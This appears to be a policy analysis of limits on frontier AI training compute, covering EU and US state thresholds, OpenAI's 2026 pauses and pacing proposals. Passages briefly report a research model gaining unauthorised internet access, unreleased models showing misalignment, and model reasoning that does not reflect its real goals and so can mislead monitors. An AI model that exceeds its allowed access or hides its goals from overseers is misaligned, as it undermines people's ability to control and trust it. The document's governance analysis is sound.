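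The European Commission, which enforces the EU law, can restrict a dangerous model on the European market or withdraw it. This power covers sales, not training, but a developer that expected to lose those sales would have less reason to pay for a training run. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that is about $2 billion, more than Grok 4's training run cost. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of that run's cost.

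Grok 4's estimated training compute was 50 times the EU threshold and five times the threshold in the two states. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run at the states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $100 million in 2025, and one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $10 million. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 1.49× a year, these costs will fall to about $14 million and $1.4 million by 2030. Many more developers could then cross the thresholds, though California applies its strictest duties only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

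Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

If this projection is right, regulators would have to deal with hundreds of models or keep raising the threshold, which the European Commission has the power to do. A fixed threshold can also miss frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, fall below the threshold in both state laws. If other developers train with as little compute, Epoch's median projection is probably too high.

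The EU law deals with this partly by letting the Commission add models below the threshold to its list, and by letting developers argue that a model above it is not especially risky. OpenAI uses separate documents for its legal duties and its own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU law and relies on legal compute thresholds, while its older Preparedness Framework manages the most serious risks without using those thresholds.

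### OpenAI's pauses

Developers have voluntarily gone further than these laws require. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause and new security rules after a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks, and monitor more of its training.

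The statement also discloses that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company would first use smaller runs to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). This is the closest parallel in AI to the 1973 reactor limit, since OpenAI also wanted experience at one size before moving to the next. But OpenAI chose the delay itself and could end it whenever it was satisfied.

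OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reports another pause. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since resumed frontier training without live internet access. It also requires a review and a written safety argument backed by evidence before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

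The pauses themselves lasted 25 days in total and had little effect on the size of training runs. If runs would otherwise have grown 5× a year, a 25-day delay leaves them about 10% smaller than they would have been on any given date. Holding back the largest run could matter much more, depending on how long the company waits.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a run in progress. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring software that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. By November, a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer that can interrupt a large run at any point has less reason to avoid starting one, much as better emergency cooling made larger reactors easier to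 license.

Other developers did not necessarily follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies had slowed the release of some models or given them to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. Axios also notes that the leading companies had all settled on the milder word "pacing".

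### Proposals to slow frontier training

The word "pacing" became popular with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development as AI systems take over more of that work. The letter did not propose a maximum size for training runs.

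In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

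As a rough calculation, suppose a developer starts a new generation every six months and its training runs grow 5× a year, or about 2.2× per generation. If the wait added its full length to every generation, growth would fall to about 3.4× a year with a 60-day wait and 2.9× with a 90-day one. This probably overstates the slowdown, because the developer could keep working with older models during the wait, and not every generation would be strong enough to trigger it. Even at these slower rates, runs would grow faster than computing gets cheaper, so only the government's power to block training could set an actual ceiling.

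David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The concern is reasonable, because compliance costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. If assessing a model cost $20 million, it would add 4% to the cost of a $500 million training run but 40% to a $50 million one. Permit costs gave reactor builders a similar incentive to build large plants. Safety rules could therefore push developers towards fewer but larger training runs.

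Sacks's objection is weaker against a plan aimed only at the leading laboratories. A small developer far from the frontier would avoid most of the burden, while Anthropic would have to accept inspectors and could lose permission to train a model. The plan would most threaten challengers just behind the leaders, which would face the same duties with less revenue.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. The companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 did not agree to limit training compute. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make later limits easier to enforce by checking how much computing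 a run had used.

### Neighbours of data centres

Local residents have had more success than national governments in stopping specific AI projects, though they usually object to the data centre rather than the AI model. Their complaints include noise, water use, lost farmland, pollution from gas turbines and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that were delayed or abandoned amid opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers had abandoned only $18 billion of these.

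Developers whose data centres meet local opposition often try again nearby. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre in August 2025, its developer pursued the project outside the city limits. Two months later, Microsoft withdrew a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but said it would look for another site in the region. Its much larger project elsewhere in the same county went ahead.

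A town that refuses a data centre therefore limits what a developer can build there, but not the size of the developer's training runs. The effect would be greater if many places refused at once, or if a state or national government stopped new construction. Large sites would be affected most, because few places have a gigawatt of power available and people have more to object to when a large site is built near them. Developers would then have a stronger reason to split a training run between several smaller sites, provided the methods for doing so work at full scale.

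### How the cases compare

Four features help to explain why some limits are easier to adopt and enforce than others.

| Case | Can the public see the harm? | Does it grow with size? | Can regulators measure the size? | Can rivals go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactors | only after a serious accident | yes, decay heat rises with output | yes, to within about 2% | yes, but they cannot easily sell the power back |
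| Supersonic airliners | yes, people hear the boom | larger aircraft tend to be louder, but speed causes the boom | yes | not for American overland routes |
| Data centres | yes, for people nearby | mostly | yes | yes, often to the next town |
| Training runs | partly, and developers see most of it first | partly | developers can, outsiders have to estimate | yes, and they can sell the model worldwide |

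Regulators can limit a technology before it causes visible harm, though such harm makes a limit easier to pass. The AEC limited reactor size six years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, on the advice of specialists worried about a kind of accident that no American power plant had yet had. AI regulators depend even more on specialists, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", but the public could not inspect them. Developers can also miss problems, because they often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and Fortune notes research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real goals.

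A reactor's decay heat follows directly from its power, but a larger training run does not necessarily make a model more dangerous. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but the danger also depends on what the model can access and how people use it. OpenAI's September pause, for example, followed a failure to keep a model off the internet, and the company responded by cutting off that access.

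A developer can count the operations in a training run, and regulators could require it to disclose the total, but they would still have to decide what to include. Before the final run begins, a developer can use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data, test ideas and train a large model whose answers then teach a smaller one. Companies can also refine one model into several products. Epoch AI counts a model and its refined versions as a single training run, but warns that some laws may count them separately. A strict limit would give developers a reason to move work into categories the law didn't count.

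Competition is the hardest problem for a limit on AI. An American utility with a 1,300 MW reactor lost no customers when another country built a 1,500 MW one, because electricity is expensive to transmit across oceans, but a foreign developer with a better model can compete for American users within days. This is why the July letter asked for an international effort. Western turbine makers could pause without an agreement partly because their Chinese rivals mostly sold in other markets.

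### Better methods weaken a limit on compute

The limit on reactors stayed tied to the same safety risk over time because it capped heat output. Better turbines could have produced more electricity from the same 3,800 MW of heat without increasing the decay heat. Raising a plant's efficiency from 34% to 37%, for example, would have added more than 100 MW of electrical output with no extra strain on the emergency cooling.

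Better training methods would have the opposite effect on a compute limit, because they produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The table shows what would happen under a limit of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run, if methods improved 3× a year and computing per dollar grew 1.49× a year.

| Years after the limit | Compute that the original methods would need for the same model | Cost of matching the original flagship |
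|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million |
| 1 | 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP | $112 million |
| 2 | 4.5×10²⁷ FLOP | $25 million |
| 3 | 1.4×10²⁸ FLOP | $6 million |

After three years, the largest legal run would produce a model that once required 27 times the limit. If methods improved 10× a year, the factor would be 1,000. Methods might improve more slowly if runs stopped growing, but the limit would still weaken.

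Regulators could compensate for better training methods by lowering the limit each year. With methods improving 3× a year, they would have to cut it to about 2×10²⁵ FLOP after three years to hold abilities steady. A run of that size would cost about $6 million, so they would have to monitor hundreds or thousands of organisations instead of a handful. A compute limit is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, while the flagship is still too expensive for most developers to copy.

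A limit based on what models can do would not weaken in this way. Amodei's proposed wait, for example, would apply after a large gain in a model's strength, however little compute the developer had used. But developers can test a model only after partly training it, whereas they can calculate a run's compute before it begins. The EU law makes use of this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training has finished.
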